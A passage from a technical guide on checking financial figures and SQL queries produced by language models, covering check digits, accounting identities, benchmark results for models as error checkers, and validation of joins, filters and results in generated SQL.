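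A program can work out the rounding unit from a figure if the record keeps it as printed. The text "412.60" shows two decimal places, but most programs that read it as a number drop the final zero. Whole numbers that end in zeros are ambiguous, because 5,000 may be exact or rounded to the nearest thousand, so XBRL records the precision separately. A report may also give the same figure twice with different precision. In an example from XBRL International's *Calculations 1.1*, a figure appears as 5,000 to the nearest thousand in one place and 5,500 to the nearest hundred in another. The true value is between 4,500 and 5,500 according to the first, and between 5,450 and 5,550 according to the second. These ranges overlap, so the two figures are compatible, and the program uses the overlap, 5,450 to 5,500.

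A tolerance set as a percentage of the total is simpler but usually much looser. One percent of Northfield's expenses is 4.1 million dollars, so a model could misread 125.5 as 128.5 and its output would still pass. The rounding allowance of 0.15 million would catch that error.

### The check digit of an ISIN

Many identification codes contain their own check, whereas an amount has to be checked against other amounts. An ISIN consists of a two-letter country code, a nine-character national number and a final check digit, which the issuing agency computes from the other characters.

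Apple's ISIN is US0378331005. To check it by hand:

1. Set aside the final 5, which leaves US037833100.
2. Replace each letter with a number, where A is 10, B is 11 and so on up to Z, which is 35. U becomes 30 and S becomes 28, giving 3028037833100.
3. Starting from the right, double every other digit, beginning with the last one. If the result has two digits, add them together, so 7 becomes 14 and then 5.
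4. Add up all the results.
5. The check digit is whatever brings the sum up to the next multiple of 10.

| Digit | 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled | yes | | yes | | yes | | yes | | yes | | yes | | yes |
| Result | 6 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The results add up to 45, so the check digit should be 5 to bring the total to 50, and it is. If someone swaps an 8 and a 3, the code becomes US0373831005, one of the test cases in Rosetta Code's *Validate International Securities Identification Number*. The sum is then 41, so the check digit should be 9. The code still ends in 5, so the program rejects it.

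This method is known as the Luhn or IBM scheme, and most credit card numbers use it too. Kirtland (2016), in *Secure Data Transmission*, shows that it detects every single-digit error and 88 of the 90 possible swaps of two different adjacent digits, missing only those between 09 and 90. People make these two kinds of error most often. In Kirtland's figures, a single wrong digit accounts for 79.1 percent of errors and a swap of adjacent digits for 10.2 percent.

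The scheme is weaker for letters. Each letter becomes two digits, so swapping two adjacent letters moves each of their digits two places. The program still doubles the same digits, and the sum doesn't change. The ISIN of an Australian bond, AU0000XVGZA3, therefore still passes if someone types VX instead of XV. Replacing one letter with another can also go unnoticed, because there are 26 letters but only ten possible remainders.

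### Modulo 97

International bank account numbers (IBANs) and LEIs use two check digits and a different calculation. The program converts letters to numbers in the same way, reads the whole string as one number and divides it by 97. A valid code leaves a remainder of 1. Before calculating this for an IBAN, the program moves the first four characters, which include the check digits, to the end.

For example, the LEI of the BBC is 5493000IBP32UQZ0KL24. With the letters replaced, it becomes 5493000181125323026350202124, which does leave a remainder of 1.

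The method works well because 97 is a prime number. If someone changes one digit by *d*, the large number changes by *d* multiplied by a power of ten. Since *d* is between 1 and 9, 97 cannot divide this change, so the remainder changes too. Atractor's *Type of errors detected by NIB scheme* extends the argument to Portuguese bank account numbers, where the scheme also detects a swap of any two digits, however far apart. No two Portuguese accounts have numbers that differ in only one digit, so a cash machine can't send money to the wrong account because of a single wrong digit.

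The following table compares the two schemes. The rates for letters and random codes follow from the arithmetic.

| Error | ISIN | IBAN and LEI |
|---|---|---|
| One digit replaced by another | all detected | all detected |
| Two adjacent digits swapped | 88 of 90 | all detected |
| One letter replaced by another | 303 of 325 pairs | all detected |
| Two adjacent letters swapped | none detected | all detected |
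| Random code in the right format | about 9 in 10 | about 96 in 97 |

Modulo 97 also misses a few character swaps. Because B stands for 11, "B1" and "1B" both become 111, so the program cannot tell them apart. The same happens with M and 2, and with X and 3. This is consistent with the description by the international standards body ISO (2003), which says its check character systems detect "all or nearly all" swaps.

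ISO designed these check-digit systems to catch errors that people make when they copy or type a code, not to detect deliberate falsification. A language model that invents a code makes a different kind of error, so the human error rates may not apply. Evidence from medicine suggests that check digits can still help. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026), models had to name the standard code for a medical term. Without retrieved reference material, 18 to 54 percent of their codes were invalid. In most settings, more than 99 percent of the hallucinated codes had the wrong check digit, compared with the 90 percent expected from a random final digit.

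### A valid code for the wrong company

A check digit depends only on the other characters in the code, so it cannot show which company the record is about. According to the LEI standard, as quoted on the software documentation site Docs.rs, the check digits verify that a code is "properly formed".

A model could fill in a record about Apple with the ISIN GB0002634946, which has a correct check digit but belongs to BAE Systems, a British defence company. It could also give the BBC the LEI 213800WSGIIZCXF1P572, which passes the LEI check by leaving a remainder of 1 when divided by 97, but belongs to Jaguar Land Rover. Neither scheme can detect these errors, and adding more check digits would not help.

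Looking up an LEI in the register can show whether it belongs to the company named in the record. The register holds the official name and address of every entity with an LEI, and the organisations that issue LEIs publish these data free of charge, according to the ROC, the committee that oversees the system. A program can compare the registered name with the company name in the record. It has to allow for variants such as "Ltd" and "Limited", but BBC and Jaguar Land Rover will not match.

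Even this fails if the model uses the wrong company throughout. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) gives a hypothetical example in which a client orders shares in Apple Hospitality REIT (APLE), a hotel owner, and an agent buys Apple Inc. (AAPL) instead. If the agent's record gives Apple Inc.'s name, ticker and ISIN, all three match each other and the register. Only a comparison with the client's order would reveal the mistake.

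Looking up a code in a complete register also catches codes that do not exist, but the check digit is still useful when the register is out of date. A code that fails its check digit is certainly wrong, and the program can reject it at once. A code that is well formed but missing from the register may be new, so the program should abstain.

### Accounting identities and their exceptions

Company accounts have three main statements. The balance sheet lists what the company owns and owes on one date, the income statement gives revenue and costs over a period, and the cash flow statement explains how the amount of cash changed. Many figures in them depend on each other, so a program can check whether they agree, but the simplest version of an accounting identity often omits a term.

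| Where | Simple version | What can make it fail in correct accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Balance sheet | Assets = liabilities + equity | Outside shareholders' stakes in subsidiaries, or redeemable shares listed between liabilities and equity |
| Balance sheet | Cash + receivables + inventory = current assets | Short-term investments, prepaid expenses and other current items |
| Income statement | Pre-tax income − tax = net income | Discontinued businesses, or a share of the profits of associated companies |
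| Cash flow statement | Operating + investing + financing flows = change in cash | The effect of exchange rates on cash held abroad |
| Income and cash flow statements | Net income is the same in both | One figure includes outside shareholders' profits and the other does not |
| Cash flow statement and balance sheet | Closing cash is the same in both | Restricted cash, which the balance sheet may list separately |
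| Income statement and balance sheet | Net income − dividends = change in retained earnings | Share buybacks and changes in accounting rules |
| Two years' balance sheets | Opening balance = last year's closing balance | Restatements of last year's figures |

Suppose Northfield starts the year with 90.2 million dollars in cash. It takes in 85.0 million from operations, spends 40.3 million on investments, pays 22.6 million to lenders and shareholders, and ends with 111.2 million. The simple rule gives 90.2 + 85.0 − 40.3 − 22.6 = 112.3, which is 1.1 million too much. Rounding can explain a gap of at most 0.25 million, so the program would report an error. But the company also lost 1.1 million on foreign cash when exchange rates moved, and the statement adds up once that line is included.

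The balance sheet might then show only 104.7 million in cash. That also looks like an error until the program finds another 6.5 million in restricted cash, which the company holds but may not freely spend.

The sum of the parts can fall far below the total when the data list only some of the parts. In the data that Panda used for FinVerBench, Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory add up to $18.2 billion, while its current assets are $35.0 billion. The other $16.8 billion consists of items that the data do not list.

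XBRL filings have the same difficulty. They can specify which items add up to which totals. However, XBRL International warns that the newer rules may still raise false alarms when a report contains enough figures to start a calculation but not to complete it. It therefore advises regulators not to reject every report with an inconsistency if they let companies add their own items. XBRL US, which publishes data-quality rules for filings, also lists incompletely reported periods as a reason totals fail to add up.

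A program should therefore apply an identity only when it knows that all the parts are present. It should also record which figures came from the source and which it calculated, because an identity used to fill in a missing figure cannot also check it. Suppose Northfield has assets of 980.0 million and equity of 560.0 million, and its report gives no total for liabilities. If a model misreads the assets as 890.0 million, the program will calculate liabilities as 890.0 − 560.0 = 330.0 million. Assets will then equal liabilities plus equity, as they always do after this step, even though both assets and liabilities are wrong.

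### What a rule checker found in FinVerBench

FinVerBench shows how such rules perform on the accounts of large American companies. Panda started with 50 companies from the S&P 500 and excluded seven that used non-standard categories, as many financial groups do, or lacked important figures. For the other 43, Panda took the three financial statements from XBRL filings, nearly all for fiscal years 2024 to 2026.

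Each test changed one figure, usually by 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 percent, up or down at random. The 15 rules detected 52.8 percent of the errors overall, but the rate differed greatly between kinds of error.

| Planted error | Number | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch between statements | 738 | 100% |
| Arithmetic within a statement | 516 | 31.0% |
| Mismatch between years | 516 | 14.2% |
| Change of a set size in any visible figure | 172 | 32.0% |

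The program found every mismatch between statements because its rules tested those links, such as whether net income in the income statement matched net income in the cash flow statement. Within a statement, the data often lacked the other items needed to check a subtotal. For example, an inventory figure can't be checked against total current assets without a complete list of what belongs to current assets. When the program detected an error, it identified the right figure 62.6 percent of the time.

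The overall rate, measured with a permitted discrepancy of 0.01 percent, also depended heavily on that tolerance. It fell to 38.6 percent when the program allowed 1 percent, 21.5 percent at 5 percent and 3.7 percent at 20 percent. The strictest tolerance suits very large companies, whose rounding errors are tiny compared with their totals. For Northfield's operating expenses, it would allow a gap of only 0.04 million dollars, less than one rounding unit, so it would raise false alarms.

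The zero false-alarm rate provides little evidence of how often the program would wrongly flag a new filing, because the clean accounts satisfied the 15 rules by design. Panda discarded companies whose source data broke the basic identities. Where a company did not report total liabilities, Panda calculated them as assets minus equity, so the balance sheet had to balance. The lack of alarms does show that the program worked as intended. Even if the 43 accounts had been a random sample of untouched accounts, zero alarms would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 8 percent.

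The version with 30 rules flagged every set of accounts, clean or altered, so its flags were no help in identifying the altered ones.

Planting single errors also makes the task easier than some real cases. As Panda notes, someone who deliberately inflates revenue may also adjust costs to keep the profit margin plausible. If all the linked figures change together, the accounting identities still hold.

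### Language models as checkers

A language model might handle these exceptions better, since it may know that current assets include more than cash, receivables and inventory. Panda tested this in March and May 2026 by giving each of 14 models the 43 clean sets of accounts and 62 with a planted error.

| Checker | Errors detected | Clean accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 15-rule program | 51.6% | 0% |
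| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 50.0% | 20.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66.1% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 93.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 87.1% | 83.7% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 95.3% |
| Seven others | 100% | 100% |

The other seven models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, MiniMax M2.5, and DeepSeek V3.2. They flagged every set of accounts, good or bad, so they were right in 62 of 105 cases (59 percent).

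Panda read the explanations for GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms and found that 39 described real differences between the visible numbers, so poor arithmetic was not the main cause. For example, the model subtracted tax from Amazon's pre-tax income and got 60.9 billion dollars, while the stated net income was 77.7 billion. A calculator would only have confirmed this difference. Panda attributes it to income from associated companies and other items, though a pre-tax figure with a narrower definition could have the same effect.

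The prompt probably made the models flag more. Its checklist included whether cash, receivables and inventory equal current assets, and whether current assets plus property and equipment equal total assets. Neither holds for most large companies, so a model that followed the list would find "errors" almost everywhere. Panda wrote a second version with an instruction not to assume that the visible items are complete, but did not report results for it. The checklist cannot be the whole explanation, because MiniMax M2.5 also flagged everything when given a general instruction and no checklist.

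Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score shows that a model can do the task under these conditions. But the later Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 flagged every clean set, so a good result for one model does not guarantee a good result for its successors. Anyone who uses a model as a checker has to retest it after every version change.

Part of the perfect score also came from the way Panda planted the errors. Raising 532 million dollars by 0.5 percent gives 534.66 million, and the decimals stand out in accounts that otherwise use whole millions. Claude sometimes pointed to these decimals in its explanations. When Panda rounded the planted figures to the same precision as the rest, Claude's detection rate fell from 100 to 79.0 percent, while its false-alarm rate stayed at zero. Qwen3's detection rate fell from 93.5 to 83.9 percent, and Llama 4 Maverick's did not change. Anyone who plants errors to test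 checks should therefore round them to match the other figures, or the test may measure how well the checker notices odd decimals.

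## Checking a SQL query before and after it runs

A database stores data in tables, where each row is one record and each column holds one kind of value. A SQL query specifies what to retrieve or calculate from those tables. `SELECT` lists what to return, `FROM` names a table, `WHERE` keeps only the rows that meet a condition, and `JOIN` pairs each row with the matching rows of another table. Functions such as `SUM` and `COUNT` turn many rows into one number.

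When a language model writes a SQL query, a program can check the query before running it and the result afterwards. Both checks matter because a query can run without error and return a plausible but wrong number.

### An invoice counted three times

Suppose Northfield's database has a table of invoices and a table of payments. In 2025 the company sent two invoices, one for 100 dollars and one for 250. The first customer paid in three instalments and the second paid all at once. Someone asks for the total value of the 2025 invoices that customers have paid, and a model writes this:

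```sql
SELECT SUM(i.amount)
FROM invoices i
JOIN payments p ON p.invoice_id = i.invoice_id
WHERE i.invoice_date >= '2025-01-01'
  AND i.invoice_date < '2026-01-01'
```

The join produces one row per payment, so the first invoice appears three times.

| Invoice | Invoice amount | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 100 | 40 |
| 101 | 100 | 30 |
| 101 | 100 | 30 |
| 102 | 250 | 250 |

The invoice amounts now add up to 550 instead of 350. In general, if invoice *i* has amount *a*ᵢ and *n*ᵢ payments, the query returns

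*n*₁*a*₁ + *n*₂*a*₂ + … = 3 × 100 + 1 × 250 = 550.

The result is right only if every *n*ᵢ is 1 or the errors happen to cancel. An invoice without payments has *n*ᵢ = 0 and drops out of the result, which is correct for this question but wrong for many others.

A correct query drops the join and only tests whether a payment exists:

```sql
SELECT SUM(i.amount)
FROM invoices i
WHERE i.invoice_date >= '2025-01-01'
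  AND i.invoice_date < '2026-01-01'
  AND EXISTS (SELECT 1 FROM payments p
              WHERE p.invoice_id = i.invoice_id)
```

Changing the sum to `SUM(DISTINCT i.amount)` would also give 350 here, but it removes repeated amounts, not repeated invoices. If both invoices were for 100 dollars, it would return 100.

Recent models still make this kind of mistake. *GROUND* (Pillai, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 100 questions about a fictional group of car dealers. Given only the table definitions, the model counted or added at the wrong level on 15 percent of the questions, for example by counting each line of a repair order as a separate order.

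### Before the query runs

The program first parses the query with a parser for the database's SQL dialect. Oracle databases, for example, limit rows with `FETCH FIRST` and reject the `LIMIT` that many other systems use. The query should contain exactly one statement, which should only read data.

Parsing a query is a better way to check that it only reads data than searching its text for forbidden words. A word search would reject a harmless column called `delete_date`. Requiring the text to begin with `SELECT` would reject valid queries that begin with `WITH`, but allowing `WITH` as well would be unsafe because PostgreSQL lets a `WITH` query delete rows. The parsed query shows what each part does and which tables it reads, including those in subqueries, so the program can compare them with a list of permitted tables. The database account should also have read-only access in case the parser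 misses something. *Schema-Aware Localisation (SAL)* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) uses both protections.

Some users are allowed to see only certain rows of a permitted table. In Pillai's test, a regional manager could see only dealers in the western region. A model given exact business definitions but no access rules left out such restrictions on 35 percent of questions. Pillai's program therefore adds the user's restriction to the prompt and rejects any query that omits it. Many databases can also enforce such restrictions themselves, which is safer because it doesn't depend on recognising every way to write a query.

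Next, the program checks the database's catalogue, which lists what the database contains, for every table and column in the query. It can then request the query plan, which describes how the database would carry out the query. The usual command, `EXPLAIN`, normally doesn't run the query, but `EXPLAIN ANALYZE` does in PostgreSQL and MySQL. If the database can't make a plan, it returns an error, often because of an unknown name or incompatible types.

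The plan can also reveal a missing join condition. If a query pairs each of 10,000 invoices with each of 12,000 payments, the plan should show about 120 million expected rows. Row counts in a plan are estimates, so a high count justifies a warning or a time limit but doesn't prove an error. Pillai used plans to count the rows in tables that a query would read from start to finish. The averages ranged from 7,000 to 32,000 for models without enforced rules and were zero with them, because the required filters let the database use an index.

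Query plans can also help check whether a query answers the intended question. *Bridging Global Intent with Local Details* (2025) describes a query for average writing scores whose plan showed an inner join, which drops rows without a match, so schools without scores were left out of the answer. A program can find the inner join in the plan, but whether those schools belong in the answer depends on the question.

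### Join keys and filter values

The invoice query would pass every check so far, and it correctly joins the two tables on `invoice_id`. But it breaks a rule about grain, the unit that one row represents. If a query sums or counts rows of one table, every table joined to it must have at most one matching row for each of those rows. The catalogue shows that `invoice_id` is unique among invoices but not among payments, so the program can reject the sum before running it.

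If nobody has declared unique columns, the program can look for repeated values in the joined table. It should exempt `MAX`, `MIN` and `COUNT(DISTINCT …)`, which repeated rows do not change. *A Cost-Aware Agentic Architecture for NL-to-SQL over Nested Enterprise Schemas* (2026) instead uses a language model to check the join columns, the grain and the handling of duplicates. A model may handle unusual queries better, but the check is no longer deterministic.

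Pillai enforces the grain with fixed code. For each approved business measure, a person writes the formula, the permitted joins and the required filters. For instance, a query that counts repair orders must use `COUNT(DISTINCT repair_order_id)`. If a query breaks a rule, the model gets up to three attempts to repair it. With these rules, no query in the dealer test had a grain error, but Pillai used the same code to enforce the rules and to score the results.

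Pillai provides better evidence in a separate test of 40 questions about American vehicle-safety data, with reference queries written by hand. Opus 4.8 answered 65 percent correctly with only the table definitions, 68 percent with business definitions added, and 97 to 100 percent with the complete system. That system also supplied the permitted joins and rules for resolving dates, so the gain does not come from checking alone. Only 9 of the 82 dealer questions that required a query needed a repair.

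The last step before execution is to check the values in the filters. A model may write `country = 'USA'` when the database stores "United States". *DeepEye-SQL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduces such errors by searching the text columns for values similar to words in the question and showing them to the model. Without this search, the system's accuracy fell from 73.5 to 71.4 percent on BIRD, a public benchmark of questions about 95 databases.

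The program should compare each filter value with the reference table that defines it, such as a list of countries. If Northfield has never sold anything in Norway, searching the invoices for "Norway" would find nothing even though the filter is correct, but the list of countries would show that the value is valid. Dates need different treatment because their labels vary. In one of Pillai's cases, a query searched for "Q4 2025" in a column that stored "2025-Q4" and returned nothing. Pillai then required every period to be written as a range of dates.

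A query can also use a value that exists in the database but doesn't match the question. Statistics Netherlands stores categories as codes, and *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (Lageweg, Goes and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of school sizes. A041906 means fewer than 101 pupils, and A041907 is the next size up. If a query uses the wrong one, it still passes a lookup because both codes exist, so the program also has to compare the code's label with the question.

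### Limiting the model to approved queries

A company can avoid many of these checks by not letting the model write SQL. *FinAI Data Assistant* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of prewritten financial queries with blanks for details such as the company and dates. The model chooses a query and fills in the blanks. This system completed every test case and was cheaper and faster than models writing their own SQL, which failed on some cases.

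The published example was an easy request for Nvidia's latest ten daily closing prices, and the paper does not report how many test cases were used. If the model can use only approved queries, it cannot introduce a new join error, but it can answer only the questions that someone foresaw. It can still fill in the wrong company or year.

### Looking at the rows behind the result

After the query runs, the program first checks the shape of the result. A question about one total should return one row, and a question about each customer should return exactly one row per customer. Monthly figures for a year should have 12 rows, but the query returns no row for a month without invoices unless it uses a calendar table.

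For the faulty invoice query, these checks find nothing. The result is a single positive number of a plausible size. The error lies in the rows that went into the sum, so the program should inspect those too. It can keep the query's tables, joins and filters and replace only the `SELECT` part:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*)                     AS rows_used,
       COUNT(DISTINCT i.invoice_id) AS invoices,
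       COUNT(*) - COUNT(i.amount)   AS missing_amounts,
       MIN(i.amount)                AS smallest,
       MAX(i.amount)                AS largest,
       COUNT(DISTINCT i.currency)   AS currencies,
       MIN(i.invoice_date)          AS first_date,
       MAX(i.invoice_date)          AS last_date
FROM invoices i
JOIN payments p ON p.invoice_id = i.invoice_id
WHERE i.invoice_date >= '2025-01-01'
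  AND i.invoice_date < '2026-01-01'
```

This returns four rows but only two invoices, which exposes the duplication. The other columns test for different errors.

`SUM` and `AVG` skip missing values without warning. If one invoice is for 100, another is for 250 and a third has no amount, `AVG` returns 175, as if the third invoice did not exist. Whether that is acceptable depends on why the amount is missing, so the program should at least report how many values the calculation skipped.

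The smallest and largest amounts can reveal a value outside the permitted range, such as a negative invoice in a table that stores credit notes elsewhere. They may also expose mixed units, since a few invoices recorded in thousands of dollars look implausibly small when most are recorded in dollars. A separate unit column allows a more reliable check.

SQL adds amounts without checking their currency, so invoices for 100 dollars and 250 euros sum to 350. The program should reject a sum over more than one currency unless the query converts the amounts first. It should also count rows with no currency, because `COUNT(DISTINCT …)` ignores them.

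### Control totals

A control total is an independently known sum or count that a result has to match, like the printed totals in the election registers. For invoices, it could come from the general ledger, the company's main record of its accounts. If the ledger shows $350 of invoices for 2025 and a query meant to total the same invoices returns $550, the query is wrong or covers something different.

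The two figures must have the same scope. The ledger might include unpaid invoices, leave out tax or record an invoice in a different month. A figure with a different scope can still set a useful limit. Paid invoices are a subset of all invoices, so their total cannot exceed 350 as long as no amount is negative. The result of 550 breaks this limit even if nobody knows the exact total of paid invoices.

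When there is no ledger to compare with, the program can add up the invoices itself without joining any other table. This catches duplication, but both queries read the same table, so an invoice that never entered the database is missing from both sums. If the program copies the date filter from the model's query, a mistake in that filter also affects both sums.

### Four quarters and a year

Some checks compare the answers to related questions, so they don't need a known total. Northfield's quarterly invoice totals for 2025 should add up to its total for the year, apart from any rounding. An extra filter should never increase a count.

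A program can also split the rows by some property and check that the parts add up to the whole. Rows with a missing value need their own part. If six of ten invoices went to American customers, three went abroad and one has no country, then `country = 'US'` returns six and `country <> 'US'` returns three. Neither filter includes the tenth invoice, because SQL treats the comparison with a missing value as unknown.

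The rule about quarters applies to amounts that build up over time, such as revenue, costs and cash flows. It fails for many other figures:

| Figure | Relation between the quarters and the year |
|---|---|
| Revenue | The quarters add up to the year |
| Cash balance | The year-end balance equals the balance at the end of the fourth quarter |
| Earnings per share | The quarters need not add up to the year |
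| Profit margin | The year is an average of the quarters, weighted by revenue |
| Number of different customers | At least the largest quarter, at most the sum of the quarters |

Earnings per share can fail a check that quarterly values add up to the annual value, because the number of shares can change during the year. Suppose a company earns $10 million each quarter and has 10 million shares in the first half of the year and 20 million in the second. Its quarterly earnings per share are $1.00, $1.00, $0.50 and $0.50, which add up to $3.00. For the year, it divides $40 million by an average of 15 million shares and reports $2.67.

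Even revenue can fail the test if the company has restated one quarter and the database still holds the old figure. The test also passes automatically, even if one of the quarters is wrong, when the data provider has calculated the fourth quarter as the year minus the first three. Providers often do this because American companies usually file no separate report for the fourth quarter.

Related queries also tend to contain the same mistake. With the faulty join, Northfield's quarterly figures are 300, 0, 250 and 0, because the first invoice dates from February and the second from August. They add up to 550, which matches the wrong annual figure.

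### A wrong year that passes almost everything

Suppose the model avoids the join error but filters for 2024 instead of 2025. Northfield had two invoices in 2024, for 120 dollars in March and 180 in October, and each customer made a single payment. The query returns 300. The table compares this error with the faulty join.

| Check | Faulty join (550) | Wrong year (300) |
|---|---|---|
| Parses and reads only permitted tables | passes | passes |
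| Tables, columns and filter values are valid | passes | passes |
| Joined table has one row per invoice | **fails** | passes, no join |
| One positive result, no missing value | passes | passes |
| One currency | passes | passes |
| Rows used equal number of invoices | **fails**, 4 and 2 | passes, 2 and 2 |
| No more than all invoices for the dates in the query | **fails**, 550 and 350 | passes, 300 and 300 |
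| Quarters add up to the year | passes | passes |
| Dates lie in the year requested | passes | **fails** |

Only the last check finds the wrong year. It compares the dates of the rows used, March and October 2024, with the year in the question. The program has to take that year from the question or from a form where the user selected it. If it takes the year from the model's query, both years will be 2024 and the check will pass.

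Comparing the result with a ledger total for 2025 would also expose the error, since the two figures differ (300 and 350). But this works only because someone has tied that total to the requested year, so it is another period check.

### Turning phrases into required SQL

PV-SQL, published in April 2026, takes some of its checks directly from the question. Tian and Zhang (2026), in *PV-SQL*, wrote ten fixed rules that link common phrases to the SQL they normally require. These are some of them:

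| Phrase in the question | Required in the query |
|---|---|
| "unique", "different" | `DISTINCT` or `GROUP BY` |
| "top 3" | `ORDER BY` and `LIMIT 3` |
| "how many" | `COUNT` |
| "percentage", "ratio" | a division |
| "total", "combined" | `SUM` |
| "more than", "at least" | a comparison such as `>` or `>=` |

Before writing the query, the model runs up to five small queries, or probes, to find out how the database stores values, for example "CA" for California. The model then writes the full query, and a program runs the database's EXPLAIN command on it, executes it, and checks that it contains the required SQL. If anything fails, the model receives a list of the faults and tries again, up to five times.

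In Tian and Zhang's worked example, the question is which three product categories had the highest share of Californian orders "shipped late in 2023". The first query included the division and the grouping but had no `LIMIT 3` and no mention of 2023. The program reported both omissions, and the model fixed them. The ten published rules include none for years, so the example seems to use an extra rule.

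A query can pass such a rule and still be wrong. The repaired query selects orders placed in 2023, so it misses an order placed in December 2022 and shipped late in January 2023, but it passes because "2023" appears somewhere in it. In the Northfield example, a similar rule could accept a query for the wrong year, because a date filter for 2024 that ends with `< '2025-01-01'` also contains "2025". A query that applied 2025 to the payment date instead of the invoice date would pass too. So would the faulty join, because it contains the `SUM` that "total" requires.

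Tian and Zhang tested the system on BIRD, on Mini-Dev (a selection of 500 BIRD questions), and on Spider, an older benchmark with simpler databases. An answer counts as correct if it matches the result of the gold query, a reference query written by a person. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with GPT-4o.

| Version | BIRD | Mini-Dev | Spider |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 52.2 | 49.4 | 71.1 |
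| Best of seven other methods | 60.4 | 58.4 | 75.6 |
| PV-SQL | 65.1 | 63.8 | 77.7 |
| PV-SQL without probes | 62.1 | 60.6 | 73.8 |
| PV-SQL without repair | 61.8 | 60.8 | 77.0 |
| PV-SQL with a model as the checker | 59.1 | 53.8 | 76.9 |

Probing and repair each add about three points on BIRD. The repair step also fixes queries that fail to run, so its gain can't be credited to the phrase rules alone. When a language model replaced the rules, accuracy fell below that of the version without repair, by 7 points on Mini-Dev. A checker that raises false alarms can be worse than no checker, because the model changes queries that were already right.

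The fixed rules rarely raise false alarms on these benchmarks, since 99.4 percent of BIRD's gold queries satisfy them. They could raise more elsewhere. For example, if a table already stores Northfield's total operating expenses in one row, a correct query for "total operating expenses" needs no `SUM`. Gold queries are also an imperfect standard. *Human-Level Text-to-SQL via Reinforcement Learning on Verified Data, Without Pipeline Engineering* (2026) describes some with wrong joins and others that count the same user twice.

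Tian and Zhang also estimated how many errors the rules miss, which the high pass rate does not show. They took the required SQL from the gold queries and reran the repairs on every BIRD question that PV-SQL had got wrong. Only 15.7 percent of those answers became correct, which would raise overall accuracy from 65.1 to about 70.6 percent. This kind of rule therefore cannot fix most of the remaining errors.

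All six models in the test were older or small, and they ran without extended reasoning. Newer models probably omit a needed `LIMIT` less often, which would make the gain smaller. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, did worse with PV-SQL than with a simple prompt.

### Rules that change a correct answer

DeepEye-SQL also uses fixed checks in a set order. It first checks whether the query runs, then joins, sorting and dates, and finally missing values and empty results. Without this stage, accuracy on BIRD fell by 2.1 points. Li and colleagues do not report the effect of each check separately.

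At least one of the rules can make a correct query wrong by replacing a search for every row equal to the maximum with a query that sorts the rows and returns the first. The new query may be faster, but if two invoices tie for the largest amount, it returns only one of them, while the original returns both. Breaking a rule about style or speed should not trigger an automatic rewrite, because such a rule is a preference rather than an invariant.

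The program should run all the checks again after any change to the query, and repeating them matters more than their order. DeepEye-SQL goes through its list of checks once, so if a late repair breaks something that passed earlier, the error can go undetected. In PV-SQL, which checks again after each repair, 8.7 percent of repairs broke a rule that the query had previously satisfied.

### Checking columns against the live database

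SAL, from July 2026, deals mainly with queries that use column names that do not exist. When it starts, it reads every table and column name from an Oracle database's catalogue. For each question, it selects the tables that seem relevant and gives the model their exact columns. A validator then checks the columns in the model's query against the stored list.

If the model writes `O.ORDERDATE` and the real column is `O_ORDERDATE`, the program corrects it. For other unknown columns, it sends the model the valid names and allows up to two more attempts. Mishra and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on 500 questions about TPC-H, a standard eight-table sample database of a trading company.

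| Information given to the model | Queries that ran | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No table or column names | 12 | 11 (2.2%) |
| Hand-written list of names | 475 | 310 (62.0%) |
| First version of SAL | 475 | 292 (58.4%) |
| Final version of SAL | 487 | 313 (62.6%) |

Nearly all the improvement comes from giving the model the column names. The difference between the final version of SAL and the hand-written list was within the margin of error, but SAL doesn't require anyone to maintain a list. The first version did slightly worse because it sometimes left out a table needed for a join. The final version adds neighbouring tables and gives the model every table when a question looks complicated.

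Of the 313 correct answers, 22 needed an automatic correction and 15 needed another attempt by the model, together accounting for 7.4 percentage points of accuracy. Mishra and colleagues got this figure by counting repaired queries, not by running the system without the validator, but a query with an unknown column would have failed if it had not been repaired.

The validator recognises only columns prefixed with a table alias, and skips those that come from subqueries. It also keeps its list of columns until the server restarts, so it can reject a newly added column. Automatic correction can pick the wrong column, because it accepts any column whose name ends in the same word. In a table with `net_amount` and `gross_amount`, either could replace an unknown column called `amount`. The query could then return a wrong figure instead of an error. TPC-H's column names make this unlikely, but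 many company databases have less tidy names.

Another 174 queries ran but gave wrong answers. Mishra and colleagues estimate that 60 to 70 percent of these summed or grouped data at the wrong level, much like the invoice query. SAL's second stage checks query results. In the experiment, it compared them with the correct answers, flagged wrong results to the model and allowed one retry, but none of the 174 became correct. The model may have been too weak, since GPT-4o-mini answered only 40.7 percent of the complex questions correctly, compared with at least 95 percent of the other questions.

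In ordinary use, SAL has no correct answer to compare a result with, so it checks for implausible totals, values of the wrong type, and results where more than half the values are missing. Mishra and colleagues did not measure how many errors these rules find. The missing-values rule can only give a warning, since a list of mostly unpaid invoices will rightly have few payment dates.

### When an empty result is correct

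SAL treats a result with no rows as a possible error. In the TPC-H test, a filter for "ASIA" would return no rows because the regions were named "Region#0" to "Region#4", and so would a filter for 1999 because the data ended in 1998. But Mishra and colleagues note that an empty result may also be the right answer to a narrow question.

Many finance queries look for problems, such as duplicate payments, breached credit limits or invoices more than 90 days overdue, and should usually return no rows. If a program has the model rewrite the query after every empty result, the model may loosen the filters until the query returns something, such as invoices that are not overdue.

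An empty result can also be hard to recognise. When no rows match, `COUNT` returns 0, but `SUM` returns one row with a missing value. A check on the number of rows passes because there is one row, and if the query turns missing values into zeros, the result looks like a real total of 0 dollars.

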